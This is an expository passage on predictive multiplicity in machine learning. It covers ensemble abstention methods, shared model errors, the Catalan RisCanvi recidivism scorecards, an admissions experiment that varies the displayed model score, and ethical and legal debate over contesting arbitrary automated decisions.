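If each of ten models were equally likely to vote either way, a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven would occur 10.9 percent of the time. That is too often to pass the test, so at least nine of the ten must agree. Five models can never pass, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25 percent of the time by chance. With twenty models, 15 votes are enough.

The table shows how often the bank would abstain, depending on how many of the possible models share the applicant's mode prediction.

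| Share of possible models that agree | Chance of abstaining, 10 models | Chance of abstaining, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 95% | 87% |
| 80 percent | 62% | 20% |
| 90 percent | 26% | 1% |
| 99 percent | 0.4% | Almost zero |

Training more models lets the bank answer more often, because a larger sample makes a moderate majority easier to detect. But the bank may then refuse an applicant whom five of its twenty models would approve. The decision about her is still contested in the sense used so far. Passing the test only means that the bank would probably reach the same answer if it trained its models again.

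Black and colleagues prove that, for any person, the chance that the ensemble gives an answer other than the mode prediction is at most the level of the test, here 5 percent. This does not guarantee a correct answer, because the mode prediction can be wrong. They also prove that if the test level is α and two separately trained ensembles each abstain on at most a share β of people, their results differ for at most 2(α + β) of people on average, counting an abstention as different from an answer. With an α of 5 percent and a β of 4 percent, that limit is 18 percent.

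The ensembles did much better than this in experiments on seven datasets, including credit, income and medical data. In the German credit data, 57 percent of the test cases received conflicting answers from 24 single neural networks, compared with 4 to 10 percent in the other datasets. When Black and colleagues compared 24 ensembles of ten networks (ten ensembles for the image data), no two ensembles gave opposite answers to any test case. Each ensemble abstained on 29 percent of the German credit cases and on 3 to 6 percent of cases in the other datasets. With twenty networks per ensemble, the abstention rates fell to 17 percent and 1 to 4 percent.

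The networks in these comparisons differed only in their random seed. When the researchers instead removed one training record at a time, ensembles of ten abstained on 15 percent of the German credit cases. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that resampling the records produces more disagreement than retraining on a fixed sample, so a bank that also resampled would probably have to abstain more often.

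### Abstaining on inconsistent cases

Cooper and colleagues set a minimum level of self-consistency. The developer trains models on bootstrap samples and gives an automatic answer only if the models' self-consistency for that person reaches this level. For example, with 100 models and a minimum of 0.75, at least 86 must agree. In a second version, each voter combines several resampled models. Such voters vary less than single models, so fewer cases should fall below the minimum.

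Abstaining always raises measured self-consistency, because an abstention does not count as contradicting another prediction. A system that abstained on everyone would score perfectly, so a higher score alone is not evidence that the remaining decisions are better.

Abstention can also change how unfair a classifier appears to be. Cooper and colleagues found that predictions on most of the benchmarks were close to fair once they accounted for arbitrariness, even before applying any method to correct unfairness. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, calls variation between trained models a significant and neglected source of error in research on fair classification.

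The measured gap in error rates between groups can also shrink because difficult cases are excluded from the calculation. Suppose a bank's model is wrong about 10 of 100 homeowners and 20 of 100 renters. The equally good models disagree about 20 of the renters and none of the homeowners, and the bank's model is wrong about half of those 20. If the bank refers them to a loan officer, the model's other 10 mistakes are among the remaining 80 renters, an error rate of 12.5 percent. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 2.5, but only renters have to wait for a loan officer, and the new figure doesn't include the officer's mistakes.

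### Requiring every model to agree

The strictest rule gives an automatic answer only if all the models agree. A bank that could search the whole Rashomon set would, under this rule, automate only robust decisions. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues tested the rule on five sets of medical images in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (July 2025). They trained 50 models of each of four types of neural network on each dataset, or 1,000 in total. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

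They then compared pairs of single models and pairs of ten-model ensembles. The table gives their results for one type of network, ResNet50.

| Images | Average error of one model | Cases on which two models disagree | Answers from one ensemble that a second confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 1.0% | 0.7% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal CT scans | 5.6% | 4.1% | 97.5% |
| Eye scans | 11.7% | 5.4% | 96.2% |
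| Chest X-rays | At least 16.8% | 3.3% | 97.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 16.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |

The last column understates the improvement, because it counts an answer as unconfirmed if the second ensemble abstained. For abdominal scans, two single models agreed in 95.9 percent of cases, and the second ensemble confirmed 97.5 percent of the first one's answers. For breast ultrasound, two single models agreed in 90.0 percent of cases, but the second ensemble confirmed 87.9 percent of the first one's answers, probably because it often abstained. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that abstention eliminates the conflict they could measure.

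The share of cases withheld depends heavily on the task. A ten-model ensemble withholds a decision whenever its models are not unanimous, so on average it must withhold at least as many cases as two single models disagree on. It cannot withhold more cases than those on which at least one of the 50 models differs from the rest. These limits put the share between 0.4 and 1.2 percent for blood cells with the most accurate type of network, and between 11 and 50 percent for breast ultrasound with another type.

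Adding models makes this rule stricter, because a larger sample is more likely to include one that disagrees. Under the statistical test, adding models has the opposite effect when most models agree about a patient, because the required majority falls from 9 of 10 models to 15 of 20.

The study also counted models with very different error rates as equally good. Two models were equivalent if the confidence intervals around their error rates overlapped, and these intervals were wide because the ultrasound test set has only 156 images. The best ResNet50 model got 9.6 percent of the images wrong, but a model with an error rate of almost 22 percent could still qualify. A stricter tolerance might have removed some of the conflict.

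More accurate models can reduce the number of referrals. A larger version of one network raised average accuracy on eye scans from 86.7 to 91.1 percent, and the share of scans on which all 50 models agreed rose by about ten percentage points. Results on breast ultrasound improved similarly. On the other three datasets, where the larger network was hardly more accurate, overall agreement barely changed.

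### Combining the margin with stability

A count of votes ignores how close each score is to the threshold. In September 2026, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate proposed a score that takes this into account in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. It starts with the ensemble's margin, the distance between the average score and the threshold of 0.5. It then subtracts the same kind of penalty as the local stability measure of Hamman and colleagues, the average change in score when the developer slightly alters the case:

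consistency = |average score − 0.5| − average change in the models' scores

Suppose three models score an applicant at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, so the margin is 0.35. If small alterations move her scores by 0.05 on average, her consistency is 0.30. Another applicant has the same scores, but the alterations move his by 0.15 on average, so his consistency is 0.20. A bank that requires a consistency of at least 0.25 would decide her case automatically and refer his.

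Banerjee and colleagues prove that if a case scores well under the average of the whole Rashomon set, a small random ensemble will probably give it nearly as high a score. The chance of a larger shortfall shrinks exponentially as the developer adds models and altered copies. The proof assumes that the developer draws the models independently, that each good model's score for the case is close to the average of all good models, and that small alterations cannot change a model's score much. If every good model is within 0.1 of the average and alterations move scores by at most 0.05, the developer would need about 120 models to be 95 percent sure that the ensemble's consistency is no more than 0.05 below the required level. The researchers call the bound conservative.

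The theorem limits how often a small ensemble refers a settled case unnecessarily. It doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will refer a case on which good models differ widely, because such cases violate its assumptions.

Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned language models many times with different random seeds and kept 100 good models for each task, using a tolerance of three percentage points. One task was to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, and another was to decide whether a film review is positive. A missed error is a wrong prediction that the system does not refer, and a needless referral is a correct prediction that it does refer. The table gives both as percentages of all test cases.

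| Task and model | Missed errors: 1 model | 10 models | 100 models | Needless referrals: 1 model | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning, BERT | 6.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 12.4 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Sentence meaning, RoBERTa | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 18.2 |

Going from one model to ten caused roughly two to three extra needless referrals for each missed error it prevented. Going from ten to 100 caused five to nine. Some of the extra referrals in the second step may come from the cut-off, which was 0.01 stricter for the full set of 100 than for the smaller ensembles. Most of the benefit came from the first few models, so a developer may need to train far fewer than 100.

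These figures assume that the human reviewer is always right, but in practice a reviewer may make mistakes or just follow the model. BERT and RoBERTa are also several years old and far less capable than current language models. Banerjee and colleagues report the same general pattern for a larger model, T0, on income and bank marketing data.

### When the models agree on a wrong answer

In experiments by Black and colleagues on two credit datasets, most of the mistakes remained when the ensemble could abstain. In a Taiwanese dataset on credit card defaults, a plain majority vote of twenty networks classifies 82.2 percent of people correctly. With the statistical test, the ensemble abstains on 2.3 percent of people and classifies 81.0 percent correctly. The plain vote would have been right in only about half of the withheld cases, so the test does find cases where the vote is unreliable. But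 the ensemble still gives wrong answers for 16.7 percent of people, which is about 94 percent of the mistakes the plain vote makes. In the German credit data, where the networks disagree much more, about two thirds of the mistakes remain.

On the chest X-rays, the models shared most of their mistakes. They predicted whether an X-ray showed a particular condition, such as an enlarged heart. Even the best of the 50 ResNet50 models got 16.8 percent of these predictions wrong, but two models disagreed on only 3.3 percent on average. By the earlier formula for disagreement between two models, both models in a typical pair must be wrong on at least 15 percent. Lockfisch and colleagues warn against assuming that a prediction is correct because the models agree, since comparing the models in an ensemble cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

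They also cite a theoretical result connecting disagreement with error. Suppose an ensemble's votes are well calibrated, so that an answer with 80 percent of the votes is right 80 percent of the time. Two independently trained models should then disagree about as often as a single model is wrong. In the table above, disagreement is below the error rate on all five datasets. The gap is small for blood cells, but the error rate for X-rays is about five times the rate of disagreement. A hospital could run this comparison on past cases before relying on agreement, because a large gap would be a sign that its models share many mistakes.

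Shared mistakes can also exclude the same people repeatedly. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital that selects patients for a care programme, using data designed to resemble real patient records. In one version, a patient qualifies if she will have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year, as 32 percent of patients will. The hospital chooses from 1,000 candidates and takes those with the highest predicted chance of qualifying. The researchers collected good models by using different features, resampling the records, changing the order of the training data, or adjusting the networks' weights.

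There are 250 places for about 320 qualified patients, so some must miss out. Any one good model leaves out roughly 32 percent of the qualified patients, and between 10 and 29 percent miss out under every good model, depending on how the researchers collected the models. The shortage of places explains why each model must reject somebody, but it doesn't explain why every model rejects these same patients.

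The mistake is clearer when the hospital has 500 places, enough for everyone who qualifies. All the good models still reject the same 2 to 5 percent of qualified patients. A hospital that referred cases to a doctor only when its models disagreed would never refer these patients. All the good models also gave Black patients lower predictions than equally sick white patients, although race was not one of the features. Jain and colleagues attribute such shared mistakes to biased data and to features that contain too little information about some groups.

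Under a unanimity rule, the number of cases the hospital refers to a doctor depends heavily on how it builds its models. With 250 places, changing the features produced models that gave conflicting outcomes to 80 percent of qualified patients, while changing only the order of the training data produced conflict for 5 percent. Some of the apparent agreement comes from a narrow search for good models.

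Jain and colleagues compare the models' choices with every possible selection that contains the same number of qualified patients. That comparison depends on who turns out to be ill, which the hospital cannot know when it fills the places. Their results show that the models share mistakes, but not that the hospital could have trained a better model on the same records.

One recommendation is to use chance more near the cut-off. In one version, the hospital gives three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and allocates the rest by a weighted lottery among the next 125 candidates. The share of places that go to qualified patients falls only from about 88 to 87 percent. The lottery gives borderline patients a chance without requiring a human to review each case. It does not help patients whom every model ranks far below the cut-off.

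### Disagreement or one model's confidence

A bank could also refer cases in which its single model is unsure because the score is close to the threshold. This takes much less computation than training ten models, and it can find mistakes that a vote would miss. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and five models all score an applicant at 0.55. The vote is unanimous, but if the scores are right, 45 percent of applicants like her will default. Another applicant scores 0.95 under the bank's model and 0.30 under the other four. The bank would not refer his case based on its own model, because 0.95 is far from the threshold, but a vote would show that the models disagree. An ensemble's average score can reveal both problems, since it is close to the threshold for both applicants, at 0.55 for her and 0.43 for him.

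The studies don't settle whether a model's confidence or its agreement with other good models better predicts mistakes. Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's confidence did not reliably predict whether retrained networks would agree with it, and they point out that abstaining when confidence is low doesn't guarantee consistent answers. But in Bhupatiraju's simulated cells, the reference model's lead identified wrong predictions far better than the smallest lead given by any good model. That comparison used the most extreme model in the set, so a vote or an average across the models might have done better.

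For the language models, a single model's margin already predicted disagreement well. Banerjee and colleagues ranked the test cases by how often the 100 BERT models disagreed on them, and measured how closely different scores matched that ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Score | Sentence meaning | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of one model | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Margin and stability of one model | 0.79 | 0.69 |
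| Margin of ten models | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Margin and stability of ten models | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Using ten models helped noticeably, but including stability made almost no difference. The researchers also report that their score clearly outperforms Hamman and colleagues' local stability measure. That comparison is less fair, because Hamman and colleagues compute their measure for whichever answer the model predicts, while the researchers computed it for one fixed answer, so even a confident and stable "no" gets a low value.

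Predicting disagreement also differs from predicting mistakes. In the sentence task with BERT, ten models missed fewer errors than one, but they referred 31 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the single model. With a stricter cut-off, the single model would also have referred more cases and missed fewer errors. A fair test would allow both methods the same number of referrals and count the mistakes each one finds. A bank could run this test on past borrowers, but not on applicants it refused, because it never saw their outcomes.

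If the bank refers cases to avoid decisions that depend on an arbitrary choice of model, disagreement measures the problem directly. If it refers them to avoid mistakes, it should also have people review a random sample of unanimous decisions, because a rule based only on disagreement will never refer those.

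## Evidence from a prison service and a university admissions office

Most of the experiments described so far end with a prediction. But when an official makes the final decision, a disagreement between models matters to a person only if it changes what the official does. Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how much good models disagree about people leaving Catalan prisons. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether admissions officers at a US university decide differently when they see a different model's score.

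### How Catalan prisons use RisCanvi

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff assess the inmate on 43 items, such as drug abuse, level of education and age at the start of criminal activity. A logistic regression model turns the answers into a score, and cut-offs sort the scores into low, medium and high risk. Staff use the risk level in their evaluations, which judges consider when they rule on parole. An audit by Eticas, reported by Euronews (2024), found that RisCanvi directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022.

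The current tool misses most reoffenders. Another audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found that the full 43-item version rates as high-risk only 19 percent of people who go on to reoffend, and 6 percent of those who do not. The auditors recommend replacing the model with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, or at least reviewing the cut-offs. Singh and Castillo looked for simpler models that predict as well as CatBoost, then examined how much those models disagree.

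### Building a pool of 78 models

Under RisCanvi's definition, a person has reoffended only if they commit a crime within five years of release and return to prison to serve a sentence for it. Checking this by hand is slow, so the data used to train RisCanvi cover only about a thousand releases. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the legal rules, and it exactly reproduced the official labels for 2010 to 2015. They then used it to label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019.

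Their models are scorecards with whole-number weights. Each item has a value of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a higher value means more risk. The model multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and predicts reoffending if the final score is above a threshold just over zero. Suppose a scorecard has a constant of −5, a weight of 4 for drug abuse and a weight of 2 for criminal friends. An inmate with the highest value on both items scores 1, so the model predicts that he will reoffend. If he overcomes his addiction, his score falls to −3 and the prediction changes. Weights can't be negative, so progress on an item never raises the score.

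Singh and Castillo used integer programming to look for the scorecard with the lowest balanced error, running the solver for four hours with each of ten random seeds. Starting from each of the ten results, they searched again for models that were almost as accurate but had more equal error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This search minimised the largest gap between any two groups in false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) or false negatives (people wrongly predicted not to reoffend). They kept the models whose gap was within 5 percent of the smallest found. At a tolerance of one percentage point, the ten searches produced 78 models.

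### How far the models agreed

Singh and Castillo tested the models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of them. Average self-consistency was 0.91, so two models drawn at random made different predictions for 9 percent of people on average.

In theory, the models could have disagreed far more. The single scorecards from the first search misclassified 35.4 percent of the test group on average. If the 78 models had the same average error, the lower bound on average self-consistency would be about 0.54, and two random models could disagree on 46 percent of people.

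The models disagree only about the remaining 30 percent or so of people. Within that group, two randomly chosen models disagree about 30 percent of the time on average, as they would if 14 of the 78 models gave one decision for each person and the other 64 gave the opposite. Most of these people have scores close to the threshold.

The 78 scorecards reach this agreement even though their weights vary widely. Singh and Castillo explain that the models largely make the same mistakes. They add that requiring non-negative weights and similar error rates across groups may have excluded models that would have disagreed more. Overlap between the items could also contribute. If inmates who abuse drugs usually have criminal friends too, a scorecard that gives most weight to drugs will rarely produce a different result from one that gives most weight to friends.

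If two models are each wrong about 35.4 percent of inmates and disagree about 9 percent, they must both be wrong about roughly 31 percent. About a third of the predictions on which they agree are therefore wrong. The choice among the 78 models makes no difference to an inmate whom they all classify as a future reoffender, but the prediction may still be a poor basis for keeping him in prison.

### What the search may have missed

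The 70 percent figure is an upper limit on the share of robust predictions because, as Singh and Castillo acknowledge, they did not search person by person for a good model that would reverse the prediction. When Marx and colleagues ran such a search on the COMPAS data, they found more than four times as many contested predictions as they did by sampling models.

The solver also ran out of time in both searches without proving that its starting scorecards were the best possible. If a better scorecard exists, some of the 78 models might fall outside the tolerance. In the second search, the solver was set to equalise error rates rather than to find models that disagree. Models from the same run may be small variations on one another. Singh and Castillo found similar agreement in smaller groups of 5 to 25 models drawn from the pool, but this check cannot show how models the search never reached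 would affect the result.

The two extra requirements are easier to defend. A prison service could reasonably refuse to deploy a scorecard that gives an inmate a higher risk score for completing his education, or one that makes many more mistakes about foreigners. Disagreement from such models would not make a prediction contested. However, the search covered only some of the models that meet these requirements.

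### Giving each inmate the lowest score

To settle the disagreements, Singh and Castillo give each inmate the lowest risk score from any model in the pool. If even one of the 78 models predicts that he will not reoffend, that becomes the prediction. The table compares this rule with other methods on the people released in 2019. The last row is a simple benchmark calculated from the share of people who reoffended.

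| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Single scorecard | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk rule | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| Predict that nobody reoffends | 71% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

About 545 of the 1,881 people reoffended. Compared with the single scorecard, the lowest-risk rule falsely predicts reoffending for about 200 fewer people but misses about 80 more reoffenders.

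Singh and Castillo defend this tradeoff by arguing that the inmate is the one harmed when a model overestimates his risk. They also point out that each score still comes from one readable scorecard. They accept that the rule reduces public safety and applies different models to different people.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks. Only 29 percent of the test group reoffended, so almost any change that predicts reoffending less often will raise accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to reoffenders and others, rises by only 0.6 points, no more than the typical variation between random seeds. On the training data, where about 55 percent of people reoffended, the rule lowers accuracy from 76.0 to 72.3 percent and balanced accuracy from 75.8 to 73.6 percent. Still, the rule had the highest balanced accuracy of the methods Singh and Castillo tried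 for combining the pool, including ensembling and random choice. A more demanding test would compare the rule with a single scorecard whose threshold is high enough to produce the same share of false positives.

The training data also favour a lenient rule. Nobody can be confirmed as a non-reoffender until five years after release, so the training data for 2015 to 2018 contain only the 1,958 people who had already reoffended. Balanced error compensates for the surplus of reoffenders, but not for the later records all having the same outcome. If staff began to record impulsivity more often in 2016, for example, every impulsive person in the later training records would be a reoffender, so the models would tend to give the item too much weight and raise false alarms in 2019. The single scorecard's false positive rate did rise, from 26.1 percent in training to 43.0 percent in the test.

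Singh and Castillo say their rule works partly because non-reoffenders are missing from the training data. They argue that every prison service faces this gap when it trains a model on recent releases, and they report that leaving out the later years made the models less accurate. This is a fair reason for some correction towards leniency. But it also means that much of the improvement may come from offsetting the gap, which a prison service could do without a Rashomon set.

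An inmate's result also depends on how long the solver runs. He might be classified as a reoffender after a two-hour search but not after a three-hour search that finds more models. A prison service that adopted the rule would have to fix the pool of models in advance. With a fixed pool, progress on an item still cannot raise an inmate's lowest score, because it cannot raise his score under any of the models. If the pool changes between two evaluations, he could improve and still receive a higher score.

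RisCanvi's three risk levels create another difficulty, because the scorecards have no common scale. One may use weights up to 100 and another only single digits, so a score of −40 on the first could mean the same risk as −4 on the second. This does not affect a yes-or-no prediction, because all the scorecards share a threshold, but a prison service would have to put the scores on one scale before sorting them into low, medium and high risk.

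The lowest-risk rule is more lenient than the new scorecards but harsher than the current tool. The current tool wrongly flags 5.2 percent of people who do not reoffend. Replacing it with the lowest-risk rule would make such errors about five times as common, but it would also correctly flag many more reoffenders.

### Whether prison staff follow the score

Singh and Castillo studied predictions, not the decisions that staff and judges make after seeing them. The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Resolution of sanctioning procedure no. PS 9/2023* records the Justice Department's position that RisCanvi guides the panel of professionals who assess inmates but does not bind them. However, in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a department official estimated that the responsible staff choose the same risk level as the algorithm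 in at least 95 percent of cases.

If staff adopt the algorithm's answer, a contested prediction becomes a contested assessment. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that staff have strong reasons to adopt it. An official who overrides the tool has to justify doing so and will be blamed if the inmate reoffends, while one who follows it can cite the protocol. This argument is based on institutional documents and theories of bureaucracy, not on measurements of what staff do.

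The 95 percent figure doesn't settle the question either, because staff interview the inmate and supply the answers from which the tool calculates its score, so they might often reach the same risk level without it. In focus groups for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), professionals did not foresee using a fully automated system but saw value in a tool for double-checking difficult cases. A score can also matter after staff have rejected it. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of prosecutors who opposed an inmate's release by quoting a high RisCanvi score that staff had already lowered.

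To measure a score's influence, researchers have to change the score while everything else about the case stays the same. Lee and colleagues did this in university admissions.

### Two scores for the same applicant

The university is highly selective and had stopped requiring standardised test scores during the pandemic. Applications were rising, so it introduced a model to help admissions officers decide where to focus. The model uses the university's past decisions to predict an applicant's chance of admission. Officers see this prediction as a decile from 1 to 10, with 10 for the applicants most likely to get in. They also read essays and recommendation letters. The university never advanced or eliminated an applicant because of the score alone.

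Lee and colleagues trained two models of the same type on the same features, Model 1 with data from the 2020–21 admissions cycle and Model 2 with data from that cycle and the one before. On 2020–21 applications held out from training, their AUCs were 0.869 and 0.878, so both ranked applicants about equally well. Model 2 was slightly better, but its older data might have made it less suitable for the next cycle.

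In the 2022 cycle, the two models gave different deciles to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, or 73.2 percent. This figure can't be compared with the ambiguity figures for yes-or-no predictions, because it includes applicants who scored 4 under one model and 5 under the other. About 45 percent of the disagreements were by one decile. About one applicant in five had scores at least three deciles apart.

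For each applicant, the researchers chose at random, with equal odds, which of the two models' scores to show the officers. The officers did not know which model had produced the score. Neither model was clearly better than the other, so the researchers were not deliberately showing officers unfavourable scores from a poor model, which would have been unethical.

Suppose an applicant scores 8 under Model 1 and 5 under Model 2. The officers see one of these scores, chosen at random. Among applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, those whose higher score was shown should therefore resemble those whose lower score was shown in every other respect, so any systematic difference in admission rates must come from the score. Lee and colleagues calculated this difference, did the same for applicants whom Model 2 scored higher, and averaged the two. Comparing admission rates by which model's score was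 shown would have hidden the effect, because each model gave the higher score in about half of the disagreements.

### The average effect of a higher score

The university admitted about 3.96 percent of applicants when officers saw the lower score and 4.38 percent when they saw the higher one. The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95 percent confidence interval is

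0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or about −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points

The interval includes zero, and Lee and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that the choice of model affected admissions. They note that the data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. But one point is a large effect when only about 4 percent of applicants are admitted. At the upper end of the interval, displaying an applicant's higher score instead of the lower one would increase the chance of admission by about 27 percent. The estimate itself corresponds to an increase of about 11 percent, or 60 more admissions if the higher score were displayed for all 14,305 applicants.

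An experiment with this standard error has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.92 points, or nearly a quarter of the lower admission rate. It could therefore easily have missed a difference that many applicants would care about.

### When the scores were far apart

If officers rely on the scores, a large gap between the two scores should affect their decisions more than a small one. Lee and colleagues broke down the results by the size of the gap and saw no consistent pattern. However, the half of the breakdown that covers applicants whom Model 1 scored higher has the wrong sign at every gap size. For example, when Model 1's score was three deciles higher, the university admitted 5.31 percent of applicants if officers saw the higher score and 1.57 percent if they saw the lower one. The paper lists this rise of 3.74 points as a fall. The overall estimate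 of 0.42 points has the correct sign.

The table corrects the signs and combines the two groups of applicants, using the paper's admission rates and standard errors. It leaves out 55 applicants with gaps of more than six deciles.

| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.5) |
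| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 (0.0 to 2.5) |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 (1.0 to 3.8) |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% | +0.4 (−1.7 to 2.5) |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% | −4.3 (−7.2 to −1.4) |
| 6 | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% | +1.2 (−2.9 to 5.3) |

The pattern is still erratic, since the effect rises up to a gap of three deciles and is strongly negative at five. But the result at five deciles depends on only 12 admissions, far fewer than the results at two and three. Across all gaps of two to six deciles combined, the higher score raised admission by about a third, from 3.1 to 4.2 percent. That is about 1.1 percentage points, with an interval of 0.3 to 1.9. This weakens the claim that officers were unaffected even when the models disagreed substantially. It is not strong evidence, though, because gaps of one decile were excluded only after the results were known, and such a choice can make a chance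 difference look real.

A similar correction applies to applicants who scored 9 or 10 under at least one model, for whom admission was more likely. Lee and colleagues report an average effect of −0.5 points, but the admission rates imply +0.5, with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.4. They also describe two statistically significant results in this group as pointing in opposite directions, but with the signs corrected, both favour the higher score.

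### Why officers might not respond to a score

Lee and colleagues suggest that a small average effect could arise because officers give the score little weight, or because they take it seriously but ignore modest differences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also show that applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often, and they infer that the scores matter to the decision. But the models were trained to predict admission, so this relationship would appear even if no officer looked at a score.

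What the score predicts may also matter. The admissions score predicts the office's own decision, so an officer who has read the whole file may learn little from it. RisCanvi predicts what an inmate will do over the next five years, which staff cannot observe. Prison staff may have less reason than admissions officers to trust their own judgement over the score, and more to fear if they are wrong.

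Lee and colleagues cite other field studies with mixed results. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, although they were often lenient with young defendants and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode recommendations based on risk scores to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. These studies examined the effect of giving judges a score or a recommendation. The admissions experiment is more informative about predictive multiplicity because every applicant had a score and only the model behind it varied.

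### What would change without an official

The prison and admissions studies give two reasons why predictive multiplicity may affect fewer people than the theoretical worst case. Good models may make largely the same predictions, as most of the 78 scorecards did, and officials with other information may reach the same decision whichever score they see. Neither study shows how decisions vary across a Rashomon set, because Singh and Castillo observed no decisions and Lee and colleagues compared only two models.

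The second reason does not apply when a system decides automatically. Suppose the university had rejected every applicant with a score below 9, without human review. By the paper's figures, at least 1,882 applicants, nearly one in ten, had a score of 9 or 10 under one model and 8 or less under the other. The choice of model would have determined whether each of them went forward. In the Catalan test group, if a prediction of reoffending automatically led to a refusal of parole, the choice among the 78 scorecards would determine the outcome for about 30 percent of people.

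## Ethical and legal grounds for contesting a decision

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant whom an equally good model would have approved. Ethicists disagree about whether the bank owes her a reason for using the model that refused her. European and US law may entitle her to an explanation and sometimes to a human review, but none of the laws and rulings below expressly entitles her to the other model's decision.

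### Whether the bank owes her a reason

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that an applicant has grounds to contest a bank's refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved her. Banks usually defend their choice of model by its accuracy, but accuracy can't explain why the bank used the model that refused her instead of the other.

They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which a developer makes without thought or without noticing it, from a random one, which the developer deliberately leaves to chance. A bank chooses arbitrarily if it deploys the first model to reach 80 percent accuracy, but at random if it trains 100 such models, draws one by lot and records why, even if it ends up with the same model.

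To restore a justification, Black and colleagues want developers to write down what an acceptable model must do and why. For a loan model, they suggest more than 95 percent accuracy, features taken only from recent banking activity, and similar approval rates for reliable borrowers in different demographic groups. Developers should also record how money, staff and data limited the search. Several models will usually meet all the requirements, so developers must choose and defend a way to settle cases where the models disagree. The researchers suggest a majority vote for public authorities, which have a special duty to be consistent, and a random choice of model by each firm for lending and hiring.

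This gives the applicant reasons for the procedure, but she can still point to a model that meets every requirement and would have approved her. Only a rule like Singh and Castillo's, which gives each prisoner the lowest risk score from any good model, would remove that objection. A bank could also compare its models first and then write requirements that fit the one it prefers. A dated record of the requirements, made before training, would make this harder.

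Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary refusal by a single lender does not in itself wrong the applicant. They go through what she might mean by "arbitrary":

- She might mean that the lender followed no rule, but an algorithm is a rule.
- She might mean that she could not have predicted the refusal. Applicants have no general right to a predictable decision, although a lender that has announced its criteria may owe it to them to use those criteria.
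- She might mean that the lender's method serves its own aims badly, for example by turning away profitable customers. Creel and Hellman find this the most plausible meaning. But she would then be claiming that the lender owes it to her to be good at making money, and they see no general duty of that kind.

One mistake does not make a method arbitrary in the last sense, because every method makes mistakes. The applicant would have to show that another method would serve the lender better overall. They can rarely show this by pointing to another model in the Rashomon set, because it performs only about as well as the lender's own.

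Creel and Hellman give a similar answer to the complaint that the lender failed to treat like cases alike. For a lender, two applicants are alike if they are equally likely to repay. A model that approves only one of them is worse at its task than it could be, so it again fails to serve the lender's own aims.

Black and colleagues require a reason other than accuracy for preferring the chosen model to its rival. But Creel and Hellman require only that the lender not wrong the applicant in some other way, such as by refusing her because of her race or breaking a promise. They limit this claim to fields without set criteria, and accept that other rights can make arbitrariness matter. Their argument is therefore weaker for parole, where the law sets criteria and the decision-maker is the state.

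### Reasons and justifications in US credit law

Black and colleagues reply that US credit laws seem designed to prevent arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant can go to another lender. One stated purpose of the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 was to protect consumers from inaccurate or arbitrary information in credit reports.

These laws require less than a full justification. As Black and colleagues described them in 2022, that Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender to tell a refused applicant the main reasons for the decision. The lender has to justify the model itself only if someone claims that it has a disparate impact, meaning that it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Lenders often respond by showing that the model predicts default reasonably well. That defence is weaker if an equally accurate model would have caused a smaller disadvantage. Under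 this reasoning, a rival model helps the applicant's case if it is fairer to her group, but not merely because it would have approved her.

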